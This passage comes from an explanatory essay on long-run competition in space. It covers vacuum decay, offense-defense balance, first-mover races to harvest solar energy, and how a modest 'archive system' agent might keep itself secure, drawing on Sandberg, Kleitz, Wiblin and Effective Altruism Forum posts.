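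The other is a destructive chain reaction, such as making stars explode or triggering vacuum decay. In vacuum decay, a bubble of space with different physical laws spreads at nearly the speed of light and destroys everything it reaches. Nobody knows whether this is possible, but the commenter thought there was about a 40 percent chance that some agent in our universe could cause it. The commenter kept this possibility separate from defense dominance because vacuum decay doesn't win anyone any resources. It still matters to the archive system, which loses its documents whether a rival takes its machines or destroys them.

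More settlers mean more chances for someone to start such a reaction. *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, imagines a billion independent star systems, each with a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster on this scale. On average, about a thousand of them would cause one, and a single disaster could be enough. But in the interview *Anders Sandberg on war in space*, Sandberg, a researcher, points out that even vacuum decay could not reach every region, because the universe is expanding and the most distant regions are moving apart too fast. The archive system could survive by having a copy far enough away, but it would have to send the copy long before anything went wrong.

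### Fighting at close range

Sandberg thinks distance protects only some targets. A missile fired at someone on Mars takes months to arrive, which gives them time to move. In Earth orbit, everything is close together and moving fast, so lasers, missiles and debris are very dangerous. He concludes that war looks unlikely at some scales but not at others. A single solar system may be hard for several hostile parties to share, and better ways of traveling between stars could make neighboring systems easier to attack.

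*In Defense of Space Offense* (Kleitz, 2025) argues that attack has built-in advantages in space. On Earth, a defender can usually hide, fortify its position and fight near its supplies. Kleitz thinks defenders lose much of this protection in space because it is transparent and remote. Attacks on land also tend to lose strength as they advance, but the causes are weaker in space. A defender therefore has to counterattack at once to keep the attacker from holding the initiative. This would encourage states to strike first, though Kleitz thinks deterrence and arms control could reduce the danger. Goodman, in the US military journal *Æther*, also uses offense–defense theory to explain why states have incentives to fight in space.

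Kleitz and Wiblin disagree less than they seem to. Kleitz writes about military operations that states might conduct, while Wiblin writes about civilizations millions of light-years apart. Transparency helps an attacker far more when its information is only a fraction of a second old. In the table's first row, a laser can miss by at most seven meters. The actual miss would be much smaller, because no satellite can instantly change its speed by a kilometer per second.

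So the archive system would gain little by moving a copy into Earth orbit. A copy in the outer solar system would be safer, and one in interstellar space safer still, but sending a copy farther takes more time and equipment.

### Getting there first

Wiblin's two civilizations are equally strong and have had millions of years to prepare. The attacker's size doesn't matter if it attacks only when it stands to gain, so the critique is too harsh in calling the result circular because it assumes equal sides. In Wiblin's example, an AI that wants only paperclips would end up with more of them by converting its own galaxy than by invading another.

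Size matters again if a rival attacks whenever it can win. *3 stages of competition* puts *k* at about 5 for a war between two developed star systems, and possibly as high as 20, though these figures are opinions rather than measurements. If *k* is 5, a system can hold off the full output of one equal star by devoting a fifth of its own output to defense. Against ten such stars, it would need twice its total output if *k* is 5, or half its output if *k* is 20.

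The assumption that both sides have finished inventing things also helps the defender. If no new weapons are possible, an agent that is safe today can expect to stay safe, which removes one of the main risks to an archive meant to run forever. Nobody is close to that point now, and Wiblin stresses that humanity lives on one planet, whose orbit a distant civilization could predict far in advance. He takes the Earth's survival as evidence that no galaxy-wide civilization nearby wants to wipe out life. It is weaker evidence against a civilization that attacks only technological rivals, since one in Andromeda won't see our first factories for another 2.5 million years.

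Distance protects a settlement least when it is new. *3 stages of competition* argues that the first settlers to reach a star would probably be only a few years ahead of the next. They would have little time to build defenses, and fights between spacecraft are likely to favor the attacker strongly. The paper guesses that this stage would last about 20 years, until the settlers had a basic set of solar collectors around the star.

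The most important race may be around our Sun. An agent could mine asteroids, turn the material into solar collectors, and use their power to mine more. In one plan the post discusses, 99 percent of the mining happens in the last four years of a 31-year project, so a small head start becomes a huge lead. If the first agent begins with $500 million of equipment, a rival that starts four years later would need about $40 billion to catch up. A reader objected that nobody with the technology would wait that long, since every power on Earth would already be racing to grow. Even so, the leader might not need to fight. *How to make the future better* points out that the solar system could supply about a billion times as much energy as the sunlight that reaches Earth, enough for one country or company to outgrow all the others.

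A satiable agent could lose its power supply in this race without anyone firing at it. Sandberg calculated that all of humanity could live as software running on solar power from part of the Sahara. Such a civilization would be very modest and could last as long as the sunlight did. But *3 stages of competition* notes that solar collectors closer to the Sun can shade the ones behind them. An expansionist that surrounded the Sun could block the desert's sunlight, and even strong walls around the solar panels would not prevent this.

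*Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI* raises a similar worry about AI systems that people build for protection. Their owners, such as police forces or armies, may have no mandate to settle space, and a hostile AI that does settle it could gain an advantage. A commenter on the post suggested that Earth would have the advantage at first, because destroying a giant space laser with a projectile would take far fewer resources than building the laser. This would give defenders on Earth both a chance to stop a rival early and a motive for preventive war.

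The archive system may also find no unclaimed place to settle if it waits until the race is over. Wiblin expects the settlement of a galaxy to take a few million years and the first owners to keep what they claim. Once they have claimed every star and comet, a high *k* helps them keep out latecomers such as the archive system. The system could try to buy or rent a place, if it still had something to offer.

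A satiable agent would do better to settle early, or to get an agreement that sets aside a small share for agents like itself. The expansionists would lose little by this, but they would have little reason to honor the agreement after they had grown. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) describes one possible solution, in which two countries could build all their military and police AI systems to obey a treaty indefinitely. Each country would need to verify how the other's systems worked. Nobody can yet do that reliably, and the race for the Sun might begin before anyone can.
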